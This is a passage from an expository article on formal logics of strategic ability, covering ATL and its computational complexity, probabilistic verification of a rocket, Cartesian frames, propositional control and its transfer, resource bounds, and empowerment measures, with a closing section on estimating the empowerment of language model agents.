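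ATL\* is harder because a solver must track how much of the goal remains. It first turns the goal into an automaton, a machine that reads the path one state at a time, and then solves a game on pairs of a game state and an automaton state. If the goal is to visit k places in any order, the automaton needs to distinguish up to 2ᵏ sets of places already visited. For the worst goals, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is over four billion for n = 5.

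The growth also appears in practice. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) tested goals that required a counter to reach 1, then 2, and so on, in a game with about a thousand states. The running time grew roughly linearly up to 11 such conditions and exponentially from 12 onwards. With 19 or more, none of the three programs used to build the automaton could finish.

The repeated calculation picks an action for each state separately, so under partial information the resulting policy may not be uniform. A solver therefore has to consider whole policies. If the agents have no memory, there are only finitely many policies, and a solver can guess one and check it. This is why the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it also gets immediate answers to questions in NP.

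An agent with memory has infinitely many possible policies. For a single agent, a solver can still replace states with sets of states that the agent considers possible, given everything it has observed. The number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, but it is finite (at most 31 for five states), so the problem remains solvable.

No such finite summary works in general for two partners who observe different things. What Ann should do may depend on what Ben has seen, on what Ben thinks Ann has seen, and so on, and these layers can grow with every move. Some games can be won only if the partners' separate actions fit together into a correct record of a computer program's run. Deciding whether the partners can win such a game means deciding whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do. Alur and colleagues therefore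 found that ATL with partial information is undecidable in general, so no algorithm answers every such question correctly.

### Compact descriptions

Most users describe a system with variables instead of listing every state, and 30 yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) therefore measure difficulty by the length of the description. They report that ATL with full information then goes from polynomial to exponential time. They also prove that ATL with partial information and no memory becomes complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ. This class allows polynomial time plus immediate answers to questions in NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP. The proof corrects an earlier result that placed the problem in NEXP itself.

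They also separate two meanings of ability under partial information. Objective ability requires the coalition's policy to succeed from the actual state, while subjective ability requires it to succeed from every state that any member considers possible. With one attempt at her safe, Maisy has objective but not subjective ability. With compact descriptions, checking subjective ability is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete even for a single move, while checking objective ability then needs only polynomial memory.

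### Certainty, probability one and probability at least p

The rower in the pool cannot ensure that she reaches the jetty, because the headwind might never stop. But suppose each minute is calm with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance of a headwind for ten minutes in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of an endless one is zero. So if she keeps rowing, she reaches the jetty with probability one, even though there are possible paths on which she never does.

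Probabilistic ATL expresses such abilities with formulas of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^≥p ψ, as in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025). The formula means that C has a policy under which the goal ψ holds with probability at least p, whatever policies the other agents follow. Setting p to 1 requires the goal to hold with probability one, while ordinary ATL ignores the probabilities and requires it to hold on every possible path.

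At the bend, the rower can reach the jetty with probability 2/3. Let b be her best chance from the bend and r her best chance from the rapids. If she rows at the bend, she has a ½ chance of getting to the pool, from which she can reach the jetty with probability 1, and a ½ chance of landing in the rapids. So b = ½ + ½r. From the rapids she returns to the bend or goes over the falls, each with probability ½, so r = ½b. Solving these equations gives b = 2/3 and r = 1/3.

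In this example, she can stay safe with probability one exactly when she can stay safe with certainty. Any path over the falls reaches them after finitely many moves, and every finite sequence of calm and windy minutes has a positive probability. So unless she can rule out every path over the falls, she has some chance of going over.

Kurpiewski and colleagues applied both kinds of logic to Perun, a suborbital rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. The rocket's control system can keep the engine running or shut it off. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened in test flights and simulations. One question was whether the rocket can finish its flight in a good state, meaning close to its planned trajectory. The results with full information were:

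| Time step | States | Ordinary ATL | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | yes, 0.008 s | yes, 4.6 s | no, 6.2 s |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | yes, 0.023 s | no, 77 s | no, 77 s |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | yes, 0.089 s | no, 23 min | no, 27 min |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | yes, 0.119 s | no answer in 4 hours | no answer in 4 hours |

The running times show how much harder the probabilistic question is. The verdicts are less clear. A policy that succeeds on every path also succeeds with probability one, so if both models contain the same transitions, "yes" for ordinary ATL should rule out "no" at 0.9. One possible explanation is that the ordinary model treats some differences due to the weather as the rocket's choices. In that case, its "yes" means a good flight is possible, not that the rocket can ensure one.

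The size of the time step matters too. For another property, that the rocket is always in a good state if it has shut off its engine, the answer at probability 0.5 changed from yes to no, then to yes, then to no again as the time step got shorter. A guarantee from such a model is therefore reliable only if it still holds when the time step changes.

### Natural strategies

ATL counts an agent as able to win even if the only winning policy is a table with a million entries. Restricting the agent to natural strategies rules out policies that are too long to state. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) describes natural strategies as ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule's condition always holds, so the agent always has a rule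 to follow.

Suppose the rower wants to leave the jetty whenever she is there but never go over the falls. This policy does it:

1. If you are at the jetty, drift.
2. Otherwise, row upstream.

The complexity of a policy is the total size of its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^≤k ψ means that C can ensure ψ with policies whose complexities add up to at most k. An agent that has this ability for some k also has the ordinary ATL ability, but an agent with the ordinary ability may lack this one because every winning policy may be too complicated. In versions with memory, the conditions can describe patterns in the history as well as the present state.

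Restricting the policies doesn't make the question easier. If k is fixed in advance and the agents have no memory, a solver can answer it in polynomial time, but if k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete even with full information. The number of policies to try grows roughly as (facts + connectives)^(k²) × (actions)^k. With five facts, three logical connectives and two actions, that is about a billion policies for k = 3 and over four quadrillion for k = 4.

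Aruta and colleagues report that NatSTV, a tool that searches through natural strategies, took about 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and about five minutes on one with 12, and ran out of time on one with 14. Their own system, in which a language model proposes strategies for a checker to test, took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 states.

### What tools can check

With full information and ordinary policies, tools can handle much larger games, mainly because they use binary decision diagrams instead of storing states one by one. These diagrams represent logical formulas compactly, and a short formula can describe a huge set of states. The tool ATL\*AS, by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, has a version that uses each method. In a game where agents raise a counter, the version that stored states individually took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version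 with decision diagrams took less than an hour and a half for over three million.

Those games end after finitely many moves, which makes them easier. The tool can then reduce any ATL\* goal to a safety problem, in which the coalition must avoid ending the game with the goal unmet. For endless games, it has to solve a parity game instead. Each position in a parity game has a number, and the winner depends on whether the smallest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. One test asked whether each of several processes can ensure that it never waits forever for a shared resource:

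| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G], an older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21 s | about 17 hours |

The newer tool is far faster on every game except the smallest, but the largest of these games has only 257 states. Its results on millions of states therefore do not carry over to endless games.

The same authors modelled an attack on five computer servers, with one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. The tool took less than an hour to check what the attacker could ensure in versions with over a million states. For the defenders, it found the smallest budget that guaranteed no server was still compromised after ten steps. This was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders turned warning signs into levels of suspicion.

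Real defenders see only part of what an attacker does. With partial information and full memory the problem is undecidable, so the model gives defenders full information and uses suspicion levels to restrict which actions they can take. Within those restrictions, a defender's policy can still depend on facts the defender has not observed. Defenders who had to rely on their own observations might therefore need a larger budget for the same guarantee.

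## What changes when the line between agent and environment is redrawn?

The tank controller with four settings cannot ensure a flood, because the pump may be off. If we count the pump as part of the controller, without changing the physical system, one agent chooses both the valve setting and whether the pump runs. This agent has eight actions, and nothing outside it affects the level. It can ensure a flood by choosing "open" with the pump on. It can ensure seven sets of outcomes instead of six, and control six instead of four.

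The theory of Cartesian frames is about such changes. A Cartesian frame is a table like the tank's. Its rows are acts A, its columns are environment states E, and each cell holds an outcome a·e, called a world. An act can also be a whole policy and a world a whole history, so one frame can cover a long process. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* renames them because it treats each one as a way of drawing the line between agent and environment, and the same worlds allow many such lines.

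### Comparing two frames

A morphism is a way of translating one frame into another. Suppose C has acts A and states E, and D has acts B and states F, with ⋆ for the function that gives D's worlds. A morphism from C to D is a function g from A to B together with a function h from F to E such that, for every a in A and f in F,

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

So g turns each act of C into an act of D, and h turns each state of D into a state of C. The equation requires any act of C and any state of D to produce the same world whether g is applied to the act or h is applied to the state.

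Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the driver who discovers a country road. Her new frame is:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from her old frame, which had only the first two rows, to this one, matching each old road and each kind of weather with itself. There is no morphism back, because the country road would have to correspond to an old road worth 6 in every kind of weather, and she had none.

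If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose a ensures S in C, so that a·e is in S for every e in E.
2. Then for every f in F, g(a) ⋆ f = a·h(f), which is in S, so g(a) ensures S in D.

Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, therefore takes a morphism from C to D to mean that D is at least as strong as C. The result also gives a quick way to show that no morphism exists. In the comments on that post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to a frame with two acts, two states and four different worlds. His list included that frame's table with its rows and columns swapped. Garrabrant rejected that entry because the swapped frame can ensure the sets of worlds in the original's columns, which the original cannot.

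### When two frames count as the same

If two rows of a table agree in every column, choosing between them makes no difference. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore treat them as the same act, and they treat identical columns as the same state. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if, once we delete the duplicates, they differ only in the names of their acts and states. For example, if we give the tank controller a fifth setting, "flush", that always leaves the tank dry, the new frame is equivalent to the old one because "drain" already does that.

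Equivalent frames have morphisms in both directions, so their agents can ensure the same sets. But frames whose agents can ensure the same sets need not be equivalent. For example, Ann, who is playing matching pennies against Ben, can ensure the same sets as a spectator at someone else's game, but their frames are not equivalent. Ann's frame has a row for heads and a row for tails, while the spectator's has a single row, for watching, with "match" in one column and "mismatch" in the other.

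Ann and the spectator can each ensure only "match or mismatch", so a list of ensurable sets, such as a row of an effectivity function, is the same for both. Yet for any given choice by Ben, Ann's choice decides whether the coins match. She can also guarantee a one-half chance of a match by tossing her coin, and she could ensure a match if she saw Ben's coin first. The spectator has no choice to make and so can do none of this.

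Morphisms can distinguish the spectator's frame from Ann's. There is a morphism from the spectator's frame to Ann's, which maps "watch" to "show heads". There is none in the other direction, because it would have to map both of Ann's acts to "watch", and her frame has no column where heads and tails give the same result.

### Observing and controlling

The theory defines observation by what the agent's choice can depend on. A set S of worlds is observable if, for any two acts a and b, the agent also has an act that amounts to "if S, do a; otherwise do b". This act must lead to the same world as a in every column where its result is in S, and to the same world as b in every other column.

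An agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather cannot observe rain, because it cannot choose to carry the umbrella only if it rains. If it knows the weather, it can observe rain, because it can choose any of the four policies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only if it rains, or carry it only if it doesn't.

The definition is strict because the agent needs an act for every such combination. Adding an act can therefore make something unobservable, although it never removes a guarantee. Suppose the agent that knows the weather gains a fifth act, putting on a raincoat, which it has to do before it looks outside. It can still do everything it could before, but it has no act for "umbrella if it rains, raincoat if it doesn't", so it can no longer observe rain.

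Nothing is both observable and controllable, provided that the environment has at least one state. The proof first shows that if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose that in some column act a leads to a world in S while act b leads to a world outside it. Because S is observable, the agent must have an act c for "if S, do b; otherwise do a". If c leads into S in this column, it must lead where b leads, which is outside S. If c leads outside S, it must lead where a leads, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such column exists.

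If S were also controllable, one row would lie wholly inside S and another wholly outside. Every column would then contain a world in S and a world outside it, which we have just ruled out. Similarly, if an agent can both observe and ensure S, then S is inevitable. The row that ensures S puts a member of S in every column, so every column lies wholly inside S.

The act c resembles the plan "I will carry my umbrella exactly if I don't carry it". A choice can't depend on a fact that the choice itself settles. The spectator can observe everything, because it has only one act and so no two different acts to combine. At the opposite extreme, an agent that chose both the weather and the umbrella could observe only facts that are bound to be true or bound to be false.

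*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this may seem backwards, since one might call the powerless agent blind and the all-powerful one all-seeing. But the paper uses "observe" to mean being able to base a choice on a fact, not being able to go and look. By this definition, the agent can observe whether the meteor strikes before the agent is born, because all its acts lead to the same world if the meteor does strike. So the theorem doesn't imply that people are ignorant of what they control, and a controller that opens a valve may still know that the valve is open.

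The theorem suggests an order in time, in which what an agent can observe comes before what it controls. Suppose you decide in the morning whether to take an umbrella, see at noon whether it is raining, and decide in the evening whether to walk home. If the agent is you over the whole day, it controls whether you have the umbrella but cannot observe the rain, because the morning choice can't depend on the rain. If the agent is you from noon onwards, it can observe both the rain and the umbrella but no longer controls whether you have it.

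### Describing the worlds more coarsely

A description of the world can leave out details. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the theory's terms, formalizes this with a function p that maps each detailed world to a simpler one. The agent's acts and the environment's states stay the same, but each cell now contains p(a·e) instead of a·e.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who may ask for chocolate but doesn't know which snacks are available:

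| | Oranges only | Apples only | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The first two columns become identical, and so do the last two. Deleting the duplicates leaves one column for when chocolate is available and one for when it isn't, so the table no longer depends on which fruit is available.

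A simpler description doesn't add or remove any guarantee that we can state in its terms. A row lies inside a set of coarse worlds exactly when the original row lay inside the set of all detailed worlds that map to them. But some guarantees become vaguer. If we merge "flood" and "dry" into "abnormal", the four-setting controller's power to ensure a dry tank becomes a power to ensure an abnormal level. Someone who sees only the simplified table could easily conclude, wrongly, that the controller can flood the tank.

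Savage raised a related worry, the problem of small worlds, that an act that looks best in a simple description may not be best in a detailed one. For guarantees, the rule above removes this worry if we derive the simple table from a complete detailed one. But people usually write the simple table directly, without a detailed one to check it against, and may leave out a column such as "the valve sticks".

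Observation is less stable, because what an agent can observe depends on how detailed the worlds are. Suppose you can learn the weather only by checking your phone, which uses some of its battery. If the worlds include only the umbrella and the weather, you have all four policies and can observe rain. If they also include the battery level, you can't observe rain, because you would need an act that matches "carry the umbrella without checking" in the rain and "leave it without checking" in the sun, and any policy that depends on the weather uses the battery. You can still ensure that you have an umbrella exactly when it rains.

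### Commitments and assumptions

When an agent commits to only some of its actions, we delete the rows for the others. If the driver rules out the country road, the result she can guarantee falls from 6 back to 5. Garrabrant and colleagues call the committed agent an *additive subagent* of the original, because adding the deleted actions would restore the original.

A commitment never lets an agent ensure anything new, since every row that remains was there before. People often commit themselves to gain something, but the gain comes from how others respond, as when a rival gives way to a firm that has publicly ruled out retreat. To represent this, we also have to delete the columns in which the rival does not give way. Deleting columns means assuming that certain states will not occur, which can add guarantees. For example, if we assume that no meteor strikes, the agent that knows the weather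 controls four sets of outcomes instead of none.

A commitment may also have a drawback that the list of ensurable sets does not show. If Ann commits to showing heads, her frame becomes the spectator's. She can ensure exactly what she could before, but she can no longer guarantee a one-half chance of a match by tossing her coin. If Ben finds out about the commitment, he can ensure a mismatch.

### Moving part of the agent into the environment

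An agent can also lose a choice to the environment. Suppose one agent runs both the pump and a valve with only the settings "open" and "shut". It can ensure a normal level in two ways, by opening the valve with the pump off or by shutting it with the pump on. If the pump now passes to someone else, what the agent can still ensure depends on who acts first and on what they see:

| Arrangement | What the remaining agent chooses | Can it ensure a normal level? |
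|---|---|---|
| the pump is set first, in view of the agent | one of four policies | yes |
| neither sees the other's choice | one of two settings | no |
| the valve is set first, and the pump may respond | one of two settings | no |

The agent can ensure the same sets of outcomes whether the valve and pump are set independently or the pump can respond to the valve, but its position is worse when the pump can respond. If they are set independently, each state of the pump has a valve setting that gives a normal level. If the pump can respond, it may follow the policy "run if the valve is open, stop if it is shut", and then no valve setting gives a normal level.

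In all three arrangements, the remaining agent is what Garrabrant and colleagues call a *multiplicative subagent* of the original. The definition starts from a team that chooses pairs (x, y) and faces environment states z. If one member chooses x, that member's environment consists of the pairs (y, z), so it includes the rest of the team. The policies in the table fit this pattern, with x or y as a rule instead of a single action.

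A team can ensure anything that one of its members can. If x ensures S whatever y and z are, the team can ensure S by having that member do x while the others do anything. The reverse fails for the safe with two keys, which the pair can open but neither person can open alone.

### Subagents in general

More generally, C is a subagent of D if C's agent helps to choose D's act, through a game whose outcomes are D's possible acts, and then faces D's environment as well. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be reached in two steps, by committing the larger agent to some of its acts and then moving part of it into the environment. For example, a corporation may rule out certain plans, and the sales department then works within the rest, with the other departments as part of its environment. A sales assistant may in turn be a subagent of that department, and so of the whole corporation,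 without being a subagent of finance.

Coalitions in an effectivity function can also overlap, but they are all built from a fixed list of agents. Cartesian frames don't require such a list, so the same definitions apply to a department, an employee, or an employee who has made a promise. Garrabrant and colleagues also contrast their approach with social choice theory, where a group and its members rank the same alternatives. In a frame, a group can have acts that none of its members has.

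One can also join two agents by letting a new agent choose which of their frames to play. Apart from a degenerate case, the new agent can ensure exactly what at least one of the two could. If the environment chooses the frame instead, the new agent can ensure only what both could. Garrabrant first claimed that control works like ensuring when the agent chooses, so that the new agent controls only what one of the two already controlled. In the comments, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, x and y:

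| First frame | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| act 1 | y | x |
| act 2 | x | x |

| Second frame | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| act 1 | x | y |
| act 2 | y | y |

The first agent can ensure x but not prevent it, and the second can prevent x but not ensure it, so neither controls x. An agent that chooses between the frames can do both. Garrabrant thanked Kumar and deleted the claim, explaining that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensuring and control was added much later. The error does not affect the results about morphisms or the proof that nothing is both observable and controllable.

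### Which frame is the right one?

The definitions place no limit on what can be an agent. Suppose we let the atmosphere "choose" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or stay frozen:

| | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| does not trap it | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can now ensure that the climate is at least neutral, by trapping sunlight. This table is the same as the one for the controller with only "open" and "shut", except that "hot", "neutral" and "cool" replace "flood", "normal" and "dry". The mathematics is the same for both, although only the controller selects what it does.

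That is because Garrabrant and colleagues assume, without explaining it, that an agent can choose freely from a set of acts. They note that this assumption fits Jeffrey's definition of an act. Disputes about which acts an agent really has therefore arise before anyone can fill in a frame. Schwarz's condition that some available decision must lead to each act would exclude the atmosphere, which makes no decisions, but one has to add that condition to the theory. McCarthy and Hayes's reason for giving their machines alternatives doesn't apply to the atmosphere either, since it does no reasoning.

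The theory also doesn't pick out one frame as correct, which *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents as deliberate. The paper objects to models that build in a single boundary between agent and environment, because real agents are part of the world they act on. It argues that such a boundary is still useful if we treat it as an approximation with known limits. Comparing frames may then show which features of an agent depend on where we draw the boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and most questions about preferences to later work.

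This answer is good for comparing boundaries, but it doesn't help much in determining whether a particular system can ensure a particular outcome, because the answer may be yes in one frame and no in another, as with the flooded tank. The choice between those frames then depends on facts about the equipment. The pump belongs in the rows if the controller's software can switch it on, even through a connection that nobody meant it to use, and in the columns if someone else runs it.

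## How do access and control set what an agent can ensure?

An engineer who says that a controller has "access" to a pump may mean that it can switch the pump on, that it has enough power left to do so, or that it can read whether the pump is running. These kinds of access enter a model in different places:

- Availability determines which actions the agent has in a given state, and so which rows its table contains.
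- Resources determine what each action uses up, and so which rows remain at later moves.
- Visibility determines which facts the agent's choice can depend on, and so which policies count as rows.

Availability and visibility can make up for each other, so the value of an action depends on what the agent can see. Suppose the tank controller with four settings loses "half". If it can't see the pump, it can no longer guarantee a normal level. It can ensure five sets of outcomes instead of six, and still controls only whether the tank is dry. If it can see the pump, it can still ensure everything it could before, because it can match the valve to the pump.

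Limited resources can restrict what an agent can ensure over several moves. If holding the valve at "half" drains the battery in ten minutes, a controller that can't see the pump can ensure a normal level for only ten minutes.

### Agents that own variables

Coalition logic and ATL don't explain where an agent's actions come from. In 2005 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge proposed an explanation that suits computer systems, in which an agent has power because it can set certain variables. In their Coalition Logic of Propositional Control, every variable is either true or false and belongs to exactly one agent. An action is a choice of values for all the variables the agent owns, so an agent with three variables has eight actions. Software for checking ATL formulas can work the same way. Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control*,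 mention a tool in which the keyword "controls" marks the variables each agent sets.

Suppose agent 1 owns p and agent 2 owns q. Each cell below lists which of three statements are then true:

| | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| p true | "p or q", "p and q", "p if and only if q" | "p or q" |
| p false | "p or q" | "p if and only if q" |

Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 chooses the column, which gives these answers:

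| Statement | Can either agent ensure it alone? | Can either agent prevent it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| p or q | yes | no |
| p and q | no | yes |
| p if and only if q | no | no |

Each agent can ensure "p or q" by making its own variable true, and can prevent "p and q" by making that variable false. As in matching pennies, neither agent alone can ensure or prevent "p if and only if q", because every row and every column contains one case where it holds and one where it doesn't. Together, the agents control all three statements, because they can produce any cell.

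### What an agent can do while the others stand still

The basic operator of this logic is weaker than ensuring. The formula ◇₁A means that agent 1 can make A true by changing its own variables while all other variables keep their current values. Suppose agent 1 controls p but not q. If q is true, then ◇₁(p and q) is true, although agent 1 cannot ensure "p and q".

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) uses this operator to define "controls". An agent controls A if it could make A either true or false while the other agents' variables stay fixed. Agent 1 therefore controls "p and q" whenever q is true, even though it owns only p. Both agents always control "p if and only if q", because either one can change whether the variables match by flipping its own. But neither can ensure or prevent a match whatever the other does, so a match is not controllable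 by either in the stricter sense.

The logic can still express ensuring. The formula □₂A means that A holds however agent 2 sets its variables. In a game with two agents, Troquard and colleagues read this as saying that agent 1's present choice guarantees A. With ◇₁ in front, the formula says that agent 1 has some choice that guarantees A. Reversing the two operators gives beta-effectivity, where agent 1 needs only a reply to each choice by agent 2:

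| Formula | A is "p or q" | A is "p and q" | A is "p if and only if q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇₁□₂A (agent 1 can ensure A) | true | false | false |
| □₂◇₁A (agent 1 has a reply to each choice) | true | false | true |

Agent 1 can base its choice on q only if it sees q before it acts. *Knowledge and Control* (van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, 2011) therefore gives each agent a list of the variables it can see, which need not match the variables it owns. In one example, agent 1 owns p, sees only p, and might want p and q to differ. It knows that some value of p would work but not which one. The paper also considers agents that don't know who owns which variable. Such an agent may be able to bring something about without knowing that it can.

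### Boolean games, vetoes and shared control

A Boolean game adds a goal for each agent, written as a statement about the variables. Suppose agent 1's goal is "p or q" and agent 2's goal is "p and q". Agent 1 can ensure its goal by making p true. Agent 2 can't ensure its goal, but if agent 1 makes p true, agent 2 will reach its goal by making q true. The goals help predict this result but don't guarantee it.

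If agent 1 wants p and q to match and agent 2 wants them to differ, neither can ensure its goal. Whatever values they choose, one of them would have done better by choosing the opposite value, so no pair of choices is stable.

Another way to describe an agent's power is by which coalitions need that agent. *Logics for Coalitional Games* (Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues) calls an agent a veto player for a result if it belongs to every coalition that can ensure that result. Both agents are veto players for "p and q" and for "p if and only if q", because neither can ensure either result alone. Despite the name, a veto player cannot always block the result. Each agent can block "p and q", but neither can block "p if and only if q", because the variables may match even if one agent refuses to help guarantee it.

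The assumption that every variable has one owner doesn't fit all systems. Belardinelli and Herzig, in *On Logics of Strategic Ability Based on Propositional Control*, relax some of the logic's assumptions to cover a wider class of games. In simple cases of shared control, one can also keep the assumption and choose different variables. Suppose two people each have a switch for the same pump. Each person's switch gets its own variable, and the wiring determines what the two switches do together:

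| The pump runs when | What either person can do alone |
|---|---|
| at least one switch is on | ensure that it runs, but not that it stops |
| both switches are on | ensure that it stops, but not that it runs |
| the switches are in the same position | neither |

These are the same three statements as before, with "switch 1 is on" as p and "switch 2 is on" as q. Saying that two people "share control" of the pump is therefore incomplete, because their powers depend on the wiring.

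### Transferring control

Van der Hoek and colleagues let ownership of variables change by adding programs to the logic. The basic step of a program is "agent i gives variable p to agent j", which agent i can take only if it owns p. The step changes who owns p but not the value of p. Longer programs can repeat steps, choose between them or make them depend on a test, as in "while agent j cannot bring about A, agent i gives it another variable".

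The tank shows what a transfer can cost. Two variables, x and y, are enough to represent the valve's four settings:

| | y true | y false |
|---|---|---|
| x true | drain | shut |
| x false | half | open |

A controller that owns both variables can ensure a normal level by making x false and y true. Suppose it does this and then gives y to someone else. It can now choose only between "half or open" and "drain or shut", and the new owner of y decides which of the two settings the valve takes. The controller can no longer ensure or prevent a normal level. But the valve stays at "half" until the new owner changes y, so until then nobody could tell from the level that the controller has lost this guarantee. Together, the controller and the new owner can still ensure whatever the controller could before, because they own both variables.

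Van der Hoek and colleagues call setting the values of variables first-order control and deciding who may set them second-order control. An agent that owns a variable p can keep it or give it to another agent, but can't transfer it just by changing the values of variables. Once the agent gives p away, it can't take p back, because only the new owner can return it.

In one of their examples, a server and two clients swap control of the variables p₁ and p₂. At the start, the server owns p₁ and client 2 owns p₂. The server wants to keep the variables from both being true, which it can ensure by making p₁ false. The clients want at least one of them to be true, which client 2 can ensure by making p₂ true. The server then gives p₁ to client 1, and client 2 gives p₂ to the server. After the swap, each side can still ensure what it wants, and they can swap as often as they like.

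However, between the two steps of a swap, the clients own both variables and could make both true. If client 2 hands over p₂ first, the server briefly owns both and could make both false. So in either order, both sides are protected only if no agent can change values during the swap.

This kind of transfer fits a key with no copies better than a password. Someone who tells a colleague a password can still use it, and an administrator can cancel an account without giving it to anyone else. The transfer logic keeps exactly one owner for each variable, so these cases need different variables or a different logic. *Action Models for Coalition Logic* (Galimullin and Ågotnes, 2022) takes the second approach, extending coalition logic to describe changes in what coalitions can do.

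### When actions use up resources

An agent can have the same actions and fewer guarantees if the actions have costs. Suppose the rower on the river has limited strength. Each minute of rowing uses one unit and drifting uses none. With unlimited strength, she can stay above the falls forever from either the jetty or the pool. With any finite amount, she can't do so from anywhere, because a headwind may last until she is exhausted. Her strength only determines how long she can be sure of staying above the falls:

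| Units of strength | Starting in the pool | Starting at the jetty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 22 minutes | 23 minutes |

In the worst case, each unit keeps her where she is for one more minute, and she drifts downstream when the units run out. She can still ensure other things, such as reaching the bend, because drifting there takes no effort. If she could tie the boat up at the jetty without effort, she could stay safe there forever. That would not help her in the pool, since the headwind might always keep her from reaching the jetty.

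Resource-bounded versions of ATL include the budget in the formula. A coalition can ensure a goal within budget b if it has a policy that achieves the goal on every possible path and uses at most b on each. Low average use isn't enough, because the coalition may still run out on some path. A larger budget never removes a guarantee, since every policy that stays within the smaller budget also stays within the larger one.

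To check such a formula, a solver can treat each combination of a place and a remaining amount of the resource as a separate state, and leave out any action that needs more than remains. The resource limit then only affects which actions are available in each state, so the solver can calculate winning regions as usual. This makes the model larger: with at most 20 units of strength, the rower's five places become 105 states. If other agents can draw on the same store, the columns must include their withdrawals, and the agent's policy has to work however much they take.

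### Empowerment

An agent either can ensure a result or can't. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, instead measures by degrees how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. It treats actions as signals that pass through the world to the agent's later observations. The agent's empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that its choice of action can carry:

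empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A at random, of H(O) − H(O given A)

Here A is the action, O is the later observation, and H is uncertainty in bits. Subtracting the uncertainty about the observation that remains once the action is known leaves the part that the action explains.

Suppose a switch controls a lamp but fails 10% of the time, and when it fails, the lamp does the opposite of what it should. The calculation goes like this:

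1. Once the action is known, the uncertainty about the lamp is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. It is the same for both positions of the switch.
2. If the agent chooses each position half the time, the lamp is lit half the time. H(O) is then 1 bit, the most that two possible results allow.
3. The empowerment is therefore about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

This agent has considerable influence, yet it can ensure neither result:

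| Position | Switch works | Switch fails |
|---|---|---|
| on | lit | dark |
| off | dark | lit |

Each row contains both results, so the agent can ensure neither, although it can light the lamp with probability 0.9. A perfect switch would have an empowerment of 1 bit and let the agent ensure either result.

An agent can also guarantee an outcome without any empowerment. A tank controller whose only setting is "half" ensures a normal level, but its empowerment is zero because it has no other setting to choose.

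Empowerment is more closely related to control. If an agent can both ensure and prevent a result, and will later observe whether it happened, then its empowerment is at least 1 bit, because it could use the result to send itself a "yes" or a "no" without error. So an agent with less than 1 bit controls nothing that it will observe. But an agent with more than 1 bit may also control nothing. For example, an agent with two of the faulty switches, each with its own lamp and failing independently, has an empowerment of about 1.06 bits. It controls nothing because every setting of the switches can lead to every combination of lamps on and off.

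In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure of power, which averages how well an agent could do at many possible goals using the best policy for each. If "lit" and "dark" are equally likely goals, the faulty switch gives an average success rate of 0.9 and a lamp that is always lit gives 0.5, but only the always-lit lamp is certain to be lit. An agent can therefore have a high average without being able to guarantee any particular goal.

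### Measuring the empowerment of language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies a version of the measure to agents in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a link or calling a tool. This version, "effective empowerment", measures how much an action reveals about a later state beyond what the present state reveals. It uses the choices the agent actually makes, so it is not the full channel capacity. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state therefore scores zero, even if it could have acted differently.

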